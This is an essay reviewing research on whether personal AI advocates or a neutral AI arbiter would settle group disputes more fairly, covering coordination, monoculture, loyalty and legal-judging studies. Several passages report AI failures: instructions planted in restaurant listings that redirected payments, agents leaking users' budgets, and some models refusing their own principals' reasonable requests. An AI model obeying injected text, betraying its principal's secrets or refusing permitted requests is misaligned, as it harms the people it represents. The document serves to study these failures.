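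The coordinator also had more information, because it saw every user's request at the start, while each agent in a team saw only its own user's request and had to learn the others from messages. The comparison therefore changes both how much each agent knows and whom it serves. The clinic scenarios also favoured the coordinator, because the researchers screened them so that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed about 80 percent of the time. This was a reasonable way to isolate coordination problems, but it means the clinic gap is not an estimate of what would happen in clinics generally.

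The clinic teams did very well after the researchers improved the agents' instructions, even though each agent still worked its own desk. This is the best evidence that poor coordination caused much of the loss. If divided loyalty had been the main obstacle, rules about when to book an appointment should have made less difference.

Agents told to win would be less likely to sit idle while their user's jobs ran out of budget, but the advocate of the user who could wait until Friday would have a reason not to say so. A coordinator would face a similar problem because it relies on users to describe their needs honestly. If the forty households knew that a coordinator put urgent repairs first, many might call their own repair urgent, and the coordinator's advantage could shrink.

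In a cleaner test, every agent in a team would see all the requests. The researchers could tell agents in half the teams to get the best result for their own users, and agents in the other half to get the best result for the group. Any difference in results between the two halves would come from partisanship.

### Who got what

The scores in the computing and release scenarios count total value, so a score can be high even when users are treated very unequally. Of the four users with 92 jobs, one needed 72 million tokens for evidence about a product launch, and another needed 54 million for ten runs for a research paper. The other two wanted 72 million for routine checks and 90 million for the project that could wait. Completing all the launch work and five research runs would take 99 million tokens and leave nothing for the other two users. With an equal split of 25 million each, only 13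 of the 40 launch jobs and four research runs would finish, and the 90-million-token project would not be completed.

The uneven plan probably produces more value, and the two users who get nothing might accept it, since both had said their work mattered less. Such a plan would be harder to defend to a household whose boiler never reached the top of the list. The researchers told lead agents not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

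Even when each person had an agent, some people were left out. Opus 5 teams left somebody out of 13 percent of the group orders and bookings they completed, and Sonnet 5 teams left somebody out of 28 percent. House rules that included waiting for everyone cut these rates to 7 and 17 percent, respectively. The figures cover only teams, so we can't tell from them whether a coordinator would leave out fewer people.

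### Delegates that bargain for one person

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested something closer to advocacy. They had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players' bonuses depended on how much value they gained. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or refused. If both accepted, the computer chose one of them at random to make the trade.

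Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. On every turn, players could use that help or decide for themselves. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't stop it.

In an earlier experiment with the same game and no AI, groups achieved 53.7 percent of the greatest possible gain. Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 62 percent, compared with about 56 percent for the coach and 54 percent for the adviser. The delegate's improvement was statistically significant on its own, but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison is also less certain because the group without AI came from a separate experiment.

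The delegates may have helped by proposing trades that were worth more to the player who accepted them. People tended to propose cautious, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip. The delegates proposed larger, less even trades, which gave the proposer slightly less on average. Players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained about 22 percent more than players in the earlier experiment, though after the correction this difference could also be due to chance.

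If these gains are real, agents that bargain for one person can leave the group better off. The rules probably matter, though. A chip trade needs the other player's consent, so each deal has to look worthwhile to both players. With the shared computing budget, an agent could use up tokens or cancel someone else's job without asking. Two households swapping repair dates are like the chip traders, but forty households drawing on one fund are more like the computing users.

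When asked which help they would choose for another game, 44 percent of players picked the adviser, even though it didn't seem to earn them the most. Another 19 percent picked the delegate, 15 percent picked the coach, and the rest wanted no AI. Many liked the adviser because it left them in control. They sent its suggested offers unchanged only 71 percent of the time, and Zhu and colleagues think the players' edits removed some of the more valuable but complicated trades.

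The game leaves out much of what a real advocate does. The agents couldn't talk, so they couldn't threaten, mislead or persuade anyone. Everyone also had access to the same model, so no player's agent was better than another's.

### One crowded road and one nearly empty

Everyone having the same model can be a problem in itself. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 50 copies of a small GPT model that each chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road. If the drivers split evenly, every trip took 60 minutes and nobody could save time by switching, so purely selfish drivers could reach the best outcome for the group.

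The results depended heavily on what the agents heard each morning.

| Daily information, besides each agent's own recent trips | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that other drivers might follow it | 95 minutes |

Without any information, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96 percent of them stayed on one road. Hardly any followed the warning, apparently because they all expected the others to follow it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by switching alone. The agents went on like this for 100 rounds.

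The same warning didn't slow people down. In groups of 20, they averaged about 62 minutes with or without it, which is what they would get by tossing coins to choose a road. Throughout the session, some people usually followed the warning and others usually went against it. This variety probably helped keep the roads balanced, although the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all of whom saw the tip and the warning. With five agents, both kinds of driver averaged about 61 minutes. With ten, people averaged 57 minutes and agents 67. With 15, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. The people gradually learned to take the road the agents avoided.

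If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. Anyone looking only at the average would have missed this difference, because the mixed group averaged 71 minutes, much better than the 96 for groups made up only of agents. The delays in the experiment affected only positions in a game, though, and a real client might notice them and switch the agent off.

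The effect varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the GPT model reason before choosing cut its average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at its normal reasoning setting even without the warning, so more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. The instructions asked all the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

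### Why copies of one model can fail together

Agents can crowd together even when nobody warns them and all their information is correct. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one computing job to finish and a choice of two servers. At the last decision, nine jobs remained. The larger server had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs, and the smaller one could process two, so the group could finish eight.

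Each agent saw a true record showing that the larger server was working again. Four of the five models then sent nearly every job there, leaving the smaller server nearly idle, and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished an average of 4.9.

Each agent's choice looks sensible on its own, because the larger server was available. But when all nine choose it, each has only a six-in-nine chance of finishing, while an agent that chose the smaller server would be certain to finish. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would probably find nothing wrong. Separate copies of the same model that read the same information have the same odds of making each choice, so if one copy nearly always picks the larger server, nearly all of them will.

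In this experiment, acting alike reduces the number of finished jobs much more than self-interest does. If somebody assigned the jobs, the group would finish eight. If the agents instead chose independently, each picking the larger server with the best shared probability (about 74 percent), they would finish 7.40 on average. Selfish agents that knew the capacities and the number of jobs would settle on 81 percent and finish 7.29, so self-interest would lose the group about a tenth of a job. Sending every job to the same server loses another 1.3.

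Ezaki and colleagues found a simple remedy that worked for some models. They gave each agent a different random number without saying how to use it. The average number of jobs finished rose from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. In one test, Sol never chose the smaller server when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose it when the number was higher, so the number worked much like a private coin toss. Giving every agent in a group the same number didn't help Sol, which finished only 5.1 jobs because whole groups made the same choice. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and kept choosing the larger server.

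Crowding did no harm when there was enough room or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round to try again, agents could all choose the same server and still finish as many jobs as possible. Similarly, forty advocates can all recommend the same plumber with little trouble if the plumber has a free month, but not if every flat needs the work done by Friday.

Economists call heavy reliance on one algorithm a monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that everyone can be worse off after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative they have, because they all make the same mistakes. It also describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to make different choices from one another when the rewards favoured it, while language models' choices remained about as similar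 as before.

The harm from agents behaving alike has limits. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* simulated a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices. The agents crowded together on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's rules. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models firms that use shared advice in hiring and proves that selfish choices always achieve at least half of the best achievable total, though that still allows a large loss. Similarity may also depend on the task, since *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) cites a study of bargaining that found no sign that AI makes people's dealings more alike.

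### When there is very little to share

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource, and varied how many it could serve at once from one to six. Populations that used different models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, but almost never overloaded it when it could serve more than about half.

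The agents in Johnson's simplest population didn't consult a language model. Each made an independent random choice with odds that matched the capacity, so if there was room for two of the seven, each tried two-sevenths of the time. The other agents never learned the capacity. The result therefore favours well-chosen random behaviour, much like the private numbers that helped Sol, and doesn't show that different models do worse than identical ones when resources are scarce. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst under scarcity, which fits the results from the roads and servers.

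Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's forecast won 84 percent of rounds, although the resource overloaded in about 92 percent. An agent in this game also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource. Since only about 8 percent of rounds had no overload, the successful agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away. They rarely got to use the resource, so their high win rate mostly reflects avoiding wasted attempts rather than profiting at other agents' expense.

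The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that this is realistic for devices that run AI without an internet connection, but a personal advocate would probably use a far more capable model. A companion experiment, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), used larger models and found that they coordinated no better than people or simple rules, and the bigger ones did worse. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) points out that Mori and Johnson's comparison of model sizes also varied the prompts and how much the agents explored, and used groups of only three or four.

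*Crowded at the Frontier* studies a game in which agents win by making the less popular choice. A stronger model's advantage in this game shrinks as more agents use it, apparently because its copies make similar choices. A household that pays for the best available advocate might therefore gain much less once the other thirty-nine households have bought the same one.

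## Would advocates serve the people they represent, and who would be left out?

A household that buys a powerful advocate still has to rely on it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that someone who delegates a dispute gives the agent private information and the authority to make binding agreements. Giving everyone an advocate could therefore produce fair outcomes only if advocates were loyal and understood what the people they represented wanted. Everyone affected by a decision would also need an advocate.

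### Who controls the agent

The tenant's advocate might come from the company that runs the website where the landlord advertises flats. Kapoor and colleagues call this a platform agent, meaning one that a platform company controls and that serves the company's interests. It could quietly steer the tenant towards a settlement because the landlord is a good customer. Kapoor and colleagues expect the first successful agents to be platform agents, since platform companies already have the users and the data, and have large investments to recover. Switching to a rival agent would also get harder over time, because the new agent would have to learn everything about the tenant from scratch.

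They propose three remedies. Governments should provide public access to computing power and to capable AI models that platforms don't own, because a small company that builds its advocate on a platform's model could lose access to that model whenever the platform changed its terms. Open standards should let agents from different suppliers deal with one another, and credentials should show who is responsible for each agent. Regulators should stop platforms from blocking outside agents and ensure that users can take their data with them when they switch. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) similarly suggests that a lot will depend on whether agents work within one platform or across several.

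These measures would make it easier to leave a disloyal agent, but users would first have to notice the disloyalty. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025), who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, expects people in a competitive market to spot and abandon such agents quickly. In Project Deal, though, people with the weaker model hardly noticed their disadvantage. Disloyalty may be even harder to spot than a lack of skill, because a company has a reason to hide it. Kapoor and colleagues concede that companies selling advocates would have the same profit incentives as platforms, and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty.

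Owning the agent may not be enough to make it serve its user either. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, the downloadable kind that Kapoor and colleagues' plan relies on. Each model acted for a simulated user through a platform whose aims differed from the user's. The models had more trouble with the platform's requests for personal data and the user's rules about consent than with the platform's ranking of options. A simple program that followed fixed rules did better than the models, and giving them a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap.

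### Talking an agent round

The other side can also try to manipulate an advocate. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered food for customers from restaurants' AI agents. Some restaurants' descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text that looked like instructions to the assistant. Almost none of this worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest restaurant.

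All the models tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 percent of the time. In most cases they almost never chose the third. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The businesses in this test were apparently identical, so taking the first offer didn't hurt the customers, but it would if a better offer were coming. Agents also made worse choices when they had more options. When a search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

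Newer models have similar weaknesses. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. The model also changed its financial advice in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about what the user could afford. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents running GPT-5.4 and other models nearly always arranged the meeting or purchase they were assigned, but often got their users a much worse deal than was available.

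Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, trace such failures to a tendency to help whoever is in the conversation. In one of their examples, a buyer asks an agent selling a used car for the seller's lowest price, and the agent states it. They tested 13 models in conversations where the other party pressed for information or concessions. Nine models failed the person they represented in fewer than a fifth of the runs. Three failed in more than half, mainly by refusing reasonable requests, including that person's own. Li and Shi tried better instructions and extra training, but reducing leaks made the models refuse more, and vice versa. Other AI models scored the runs, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes by phone.

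A leak can change a settlement by hundreds of pounds. Suppose the tenant of the damp flat would accept as little as £200 and the landlord would pay up to £600, and both limits are private. If only the tenant's advocate reveals its limit, they will probably settle near £200, and if only the landlord's does, near £600. If both advocates were equally likely to leak, the harm might be small on average, but a landlord who could afford a more reliable advocate would gain. Secrecy can also make an accurate decision less likely, as when an advocate serves the tenant well by never mentioning the indoor laundry.

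### Standing in for someone

Even a loyal advocate has to know what its principal wants. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions, such as a wealth tax, in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion and then critiqued an AI system's draft of a common position, which the system revised.

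Jarrett and colleagues trained two language models to write the critiques instead. The models saw the person's opinion on the question and what they had written about other questions. The researchers argue that a good representative need not repeat the person's words, as long as the group reaches an outcome its members value just as much. They tested the models on 462 people whose records they had kept out of training.

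When the trained models replaced one person's critique or everyone's, estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained versions did significantly worse. What a person had written about other topics was a much better guide than facts such as their age, region and party.

This is still some way from a personal advocate, because people wrote the original opinions themselves and another AI model estimated how much they would agree with the result. Replacing one person's critique with a model's made fairly little difference, even with the smallest untrained model, apparently because the drafting system tended to ignore critiques that differed from the rest. That tendency protects a group from one bad representative, but it would also discount a real person's unusual objection. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulations, not for replacing people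 in real decisions.

An AI's errors do more harm when they all favour the same side. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had two AI models predict how people in three American election surveys had voted from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. About 85 percent of the predictions were right, yet the predicted vote share of some groups was off by 10 points or more. If 15 predictions are wrong in a group of 100 voters, and eight of the errors favour the Democrat and seven the Republican, the group's predicted vote share is off by one point. If all 15 favour the Democrat, it is off by 15 points.

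Asking the models several times did not help, because they repeated the same mistakes, and telling them to be fair could double the error for a group. Hiding people's education from the model cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's largest error for any education group by 64 percent, but hiding race raised the average group error by more than 40 percent. A personal advocate would have far more than six facts about the person it represents, and it could ask them for more. The results are more worrying for estimating what people want when they don't vote or are hard to reach, another use that Qi and colleagues mention.

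### The arguments a principal never hears

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions for them, often without the user present. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 on a measure where identical texts score 1. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison with interview-based opinions is rough, since there were only 33 of them, but it suggests that agents may fill gaps in their information about users with the model's usual answer.

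Users could correct their agents at any time, and they received a weekly email prompting them to review something their agent had done. Only eight of 91 users ever revised an opinion, and the rest may have been satisfied or may never have checked.

Even a perfect record of someone's opinion can go out of date during a discussion. Suppose a ground-floor resident tells her advocate to get the boiler fixed before the roof. At a meeting, she might change her mind after learning that water is dripping onto a child's bed on the top floor. If only the advocates meet, hers may get the boiler fixed first, even though she would gladly have waited had she known about the leak. Low and colleagues point out that a central purpose of deliberation is to change people's minds through an exchange of reasons, and that delegation leaves most of this exchange to the agents.

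The loss is small if the principal only wants the largest possible refund. It is larger when neighbours have to decide what they owe one another, because their first opinions may differ from the ones they would hold after thinking it over. An advocate could report the best argument it had heard against its principal's position and ask whether to carry on. But this would take some of the principal's time, and saving time is much of the reason for having an advocate.

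### Large groups with small stakes

Advocates might help people who have little influence now because organising isn't worth their while. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act on interests their members share. If campaigners win a better housing law, every tenant benefits, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake have less of this problem, because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign.

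Suppose a new rule would cost 10,000 tenants £20 each and earn five landlords £30,000 each. The tenants would lose £200,000 in total, more than the £150,000 the landlords would gain. But a landlord who spends £5,000 lobbying for the rule still gains £25,000 if it passes, while a tenant who spends an evening fighting it has probably lost more than £20 worth of time.

An AI advocate could read the proposal, find the other tenants and draft a joint response for very little money. Kapoor and colleagues expect advocates to do some of this work. Krier imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a collective price for a factory's extra emissions. Obadia (2026) sets out similar hopes in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA.

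Making it easier to organise solves only part of Olson's problem. Suppose the campaign asks each tenant for £1, and each extra pound raises the chance of defeating the rule by one in 10,000. A tenant who pays can expect to gain only a fifth of a penny from that pound, so an advocate loyal to that tenant alone should advise leaving the others to pay. Agents could make pledges that take effect only if, say, 9,000 tenants sign, but each tenant would still prefer to be one of the 1,000 who don't.

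If the larger group does organise, its opponent may become more honest. *Extremists into Truthtellers*, by Bonardi, Cadot and Cottier, models a firm with a lot at stake and a consumer group with little, both supplying information to a well-meaning government. The two lobbies always spend too much, but under some conditions the firm gives the government unbiased information to insure itself against a win for the consumers.

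### Bargaining from what people already have

Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal that left both better off. Krier thinks AI agents could make such deals routine. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent could charge delivery lorries a "clean air fee", and each lorry's agent would compare the fee with the cost of another route. Homeowners facing a developer could each privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these into one joint offer. Krier says owners would not gain by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price. But if every owner has to agree, whoever asks for the most sets that price and could gain by asking for more.

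A bigger difficulty is that the price people will accept depends on how much money they have. Suppose a factory's fumes would do equal harm on two streets. Households on the rich street want £5,000 each to accept the fumes, while households on the poor street are behind with the rent and will take £500. The factory goes to the poor street with everyone's consent. A coalition might get the poorer households more than £500, but their street would probably still be cheaper.

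Starting rights also matter. A household with a right to clean air might demand £500 from a factory that wants to pollute. If the factory has a right to pollute, the household must pay it to stop, and may be able to offer only £50. Krier accepts that wealth and starting rights affect the result, and thinks democratic politics should settle the rights. Krier also suggests vouchers or computing credits for people who can't afford an agent, possibly a "right to an agent", and equal votes instead of payments for some community decisions. Vouchers would narrow the gap between advocates, but a poor household with an excellent advocate might still be able to offer only £50. Equal votes deal with that problem more directly.

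### People nobody speaks for

If agents on one street charge lorries a fee, the lorries may take a street where nobody has an agent and they can pass for free. People without advocates could then be worse off than if no one had an advocate. They may also be the people who most need one. Greiner and Pattanayak suspected the same of people who never phone a legal clinic.

A government could assign non-users an advocate, but an unrepresentative one can be worse than none. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulated votes on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau in which other voters stood in for those who stayed away. When every absent voter had a personal delegate, the result scored 0.825 for accuracy, compared with 0.847 when nobody stood in for them. The delegates were older voters who gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a boules project, so those projects usually weren't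 funded. The score rose to 0.862 when the constituency held an internal election to decide what to support.

Children usually have an adult who can instruct an advocate for them. This works when the adult wants what is good for the child, as with the parent of a child with asthma, but it may fail when their interests differ. The figures on the California custody disputes cover the parents' lawyers, but the child had at least as much at stake as either parent.

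People who are not yet born can't instruct an advocate. Suppose the forty households can replace their roof for £40,000, or patch it for £10,000, which would rot the timbers within ten years. Owners who plan to sell before then all gain from the patch. Their advocates could agree on it, and each owner could defend the deal as Fuller's farmer did, as good for everyone who made it. A buyer's surveyor might spot the problem and bring down the price, which gives the owners some reason to care, but no one checks such deals on behalf of people who are not yet born. A government could appoint an advocate for them, but they could never correct or dismiss it, so in practice it would answer to whoever had written its instructions.

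## What would a neutral AI arbiter do better, and where would it fail?

An arbiter with no client could consider the people who will own the forty flats in 20 years, who have no advocate now. It could also give every current household equal attention, whatever each can afford to spend. A careful human investigator costs too much for most disputes over a £600 refund, but an AI investigator might not. So far, researchers have mostly tested AI as a judge that reads a finished file, and much less as an investigator that must find what the file is missing.

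### What a single arbiter could save

In the dispute over the damp flat, the landlord and tenant would send their documents to the same AI arbiter, which could ask either of them for more and order a moisture reading. The landlord would gain little by commissioning 20 valuations to the tenant's five, because the arbiter would collect its own. In Parisi's model, the parties would spend nothing on the contest if the decision rested entirely on the arbiter's evidence, but someone would have to pay for the arbiter.

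Seeing all the evidence together also seems to help. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did better after reading the whole story than after a debate about it, and the coordinator in the sharing experiments usually did better than a team of agents.

A neutral arbiter has no reason to exaggerate, but the people who talk to it still have one. A tenant could describe a small patch of mould as a wall black with it, so the arbiter would need evidence that doesn't come from either party.

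### Does AI treat the parties alike?

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. It was an appeal against a war crimes conviction. Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and the others received one that supported overturning it. In some versions the defendant regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, and in others he mocked the court and showed no remorse. His character was meant to be irrelevant to the legal question.

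GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and defendant. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic man, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only about 40 percent of the judges did. The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic man overall, though none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Whether the defendant was sympathetic had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's decisions.

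A tenant whom people tend to dislike might want an arbiter like this. But GPT-4o gave the precedent less weight than simply following the law would require. It upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when the precedent supported overturning it, and Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards confirming the lower court's decision. The trial judgment, at roughly 164,000 words, was also too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summary.

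A newer model did much better on a more ordinary case. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-5 to repeat an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges chose which state's law applied to a car accident. Nebraska law would give a badly injured woman the full $750,000 for her pain and suffering, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000. In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer the experiment's designers considered correct. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, gave that answer 52 percent of the time.

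Posner and Saran doubt that the judges erred every time they departed from the designers' answer. The designers considered applying the cap correct for 46 percent of the judges, but only 31 percent applied it. Some may have thought it unjust to deny the woman two-thirds of her compensation, and in half the cases the law was a flexible standard that arguably let them act on that view. GPT-5 applied the law more strictly, but whether that made it a better judge depends on what people want from judges.

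Models have been less even-handed at sentencing. For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked 16 models to sentence the defendant. On average, the sentence differed in more than 15 percent of cases, and every model had statistically significant biases. Larger and newer models were no fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of the real courts tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had picked up the courts' biases.

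Some of those differences may have been random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 about 500 disputes based on real cases. All three sometimes picked a different winner when asked the identical question again, even on settings meant to prevent this. However, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examined disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket and found that advanced models gave stable answers that mostly agreed with the final rulings. Token holders decided those rulings by vote, so agreeing with them doesn't prove the models were accurate.

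The differences between these studies are probably due to the task as well as the model. The case given to GPT-5 had only two possible answers, and the designers had fixed which one was correct. A criminal sentence can be any number of months, which leaves more room for bias. Deciding how much rent to refund for a winter of mould is more like sentencing.

### Settling on a theory too early

A single investigator can go wrong long before the decision, by forming a theory and then looking mainly for evidence that supports it. This problem has been officially examined in the Netherlands, where judges rely heavily on a file compiled by police and prosecutors. In 2000, somebody murdered a ten-year-old girl in a park in Schiedam and badly injured her friend. Police came to suspect a passer-by who had called for help. He confessed under interrogation, then withdrew the confession. Neither DNA from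 the scene nor the surviving boy's description of the attacker matched him, but the courts convicted him. He was cleared only after another man confessed in 2004.

An official review led by Frits Posthumus criticised the investigators for tunnel vision, and the prosecution service then set up a committee to re-examine other closed cases. One was the case of Lucia de Berk, a nurse serving a life sentence for murdering patients. A court acquitted her in 2010.

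Opposing lawyers don't reliably prevent tunnel vision either. In 1992, a jury in Ontario convicted Guy Paul Morin of murdering a nine-year-old neighbour, and DNA evidence cleared him in 1995. The public inquiry blamed tunnel vision among the police and prosecutors, although defence lawyers had represented Morin at two trials. An advocate can challenge the official theory but may not have the money or the laboratory to develop a better one.

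Counting such cases can't show which procedure convicts more innocent people, because the number of known errors depends on how easily a prisoner can reopen a case, whether the police kept the DNA and how many people are looking for errors. A country that never re-examined convictions would have no known errors. Most American convictions also follow guilty pleas, which leave little trial evidence to check. Gross and colleagues estimated in 2014 that at least 4 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States were innocent. But death sentences get unusually close review, and the Netherlands has no death sentences to compare.

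An AI investigator could have the same weakness, as the AI jurors in one simulation did. But unlike a detective, it can start again without remembering its first theory. A housing court could run the investigation several times, with the documents in a different order each time, and send an inspector whenever the answers disagreed. This should catch conclusions that depend on which document the system read first, but not mistakes it makes every time.

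### The same mistake in every case

GPT-4.1, one of the other models in *Silicon Formalism*, made this kind of mistake. In half of the cases, the law of the place where the accident happened should have applied, and in the other half, the law of the state where both people lived. GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where they lived, so it was wrong in half of the cases.

GPT-4.1's overall score of 50 percent was close to the judges' 52 percent, but the judges disagreed with one another, so someone who lost before one might have won before another. An appeal from GPT-4.1 to a second copy of itself would have been pointless. If human judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make their errors independently, a majority of three would be right 78 percent of the time. Three copies of a model that is right 70 percent of the time, and always fails in the same cases, would still be right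 only 70 percent of the time.

Repeated errors can also all favour one side. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether leading models could apply rules with exceptions inside exceptions, such as rules on who qualifies for a benefit. In the first round of tests, every error denied someone something they were entitled to. A benefits office that used such a model would save money through the model's mistakes, so it would have little reason to look for them. Applicants would have a reason, but many would assume the refusal was correct.

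Advocates have a clear advantage here, because the losing side's advocate is supposed to look for the arbiter's errors. Without advocates, a tenant would have to notice that the arbiter had misread a surveyor's report. A second AI could check each decision, but it might be too lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. It gave much higher marks for legal reasoning than the human examiners did and overlooked many of the flaws they found, although it had been given the correct analysis.

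Uniform mistakes are easier to correct once somebody finds them. If an AI arbiter misreads the same clause in 500 leases, a court can find all 500 cases and decide them again. It would be much harder to find 500 tenants whose cases were wrongly decided by dozens of human judges for different reasons.

### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who agree to rely on documents alone. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the association trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. That should make its decisions consistent with past awards, but it may also repeat any unfairness in them. An arbiter trained on housing court rulings would learn from cases in which most landlords had lawyers and hardly any tenants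 did.

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides submit their arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award and selects a human arbitrator from the association's list, who can approve the draft, edit it or rewrite it completely. Neither the AI nor the human may consider anything that the parties didn't submit, so the arbiter is passive, like the judge in an ordinary housing court.

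The parties have few ways to find or correct a mistake in the reasoning. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they never see the AI's analysis of the main issues or its draft award. Once the award is final, the human arbitrator can correct only minor errors, such as typos or arithmetic mistakes. The parties can agree at the start to make the award advisory, which protects them better but may leave the dispute unresolved.

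Filing a claim costs $2,500, including the human arbitrator's pay. That may be a bargain for a builder owed $80,000, but it is no use to a tenant who wants £600 back. People still have to run the service and check the awards, even if the computing is cheap.

The association reports that early results show cases finishing 20 to 25 percent faster and costing at least 35 percent less. It is unclear what these figures measure. *The AI Arbitrator*, published by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in May 2026, repeats much the same savings but reports that the tool had issued no awards by March. The figures available then must have come from something other than finished cases, such as trials or projections. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the association is cutting cases from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, which would be 40 to 50 percent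 faster. None of these figures measures whether the decisions are right.

### Would people accept the decision?

Quinn Emanuel attributes the lack of awards partly to the need for both sides to consent. A company that expects to win by delaying, or by having the better lawyer, has a good reason to refuse a quick and even-handed procedure, even if it trusts the AI. A voluntary arbiter may therefore be least available in the disputes where it would help the weaker side most.

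Experiments suggest that people start out sceptical of AI judges but can change their minds. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people thought procedures with a human judge were fairer than those with an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. People seemed to doubt the AI's accuracy and thoroughness more than whether the parties could have their say. If so, good evidence of accuracy might win many of them over. But the participants read about imaginary cases, and people who lose real ones may feel differently.

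Experience with AI may also increase trust in it. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) describes a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it considerably more than those who didn't. But people who already trusted AI were probably more likely to start using it, and the association sells an AI product to the people it surveyed.

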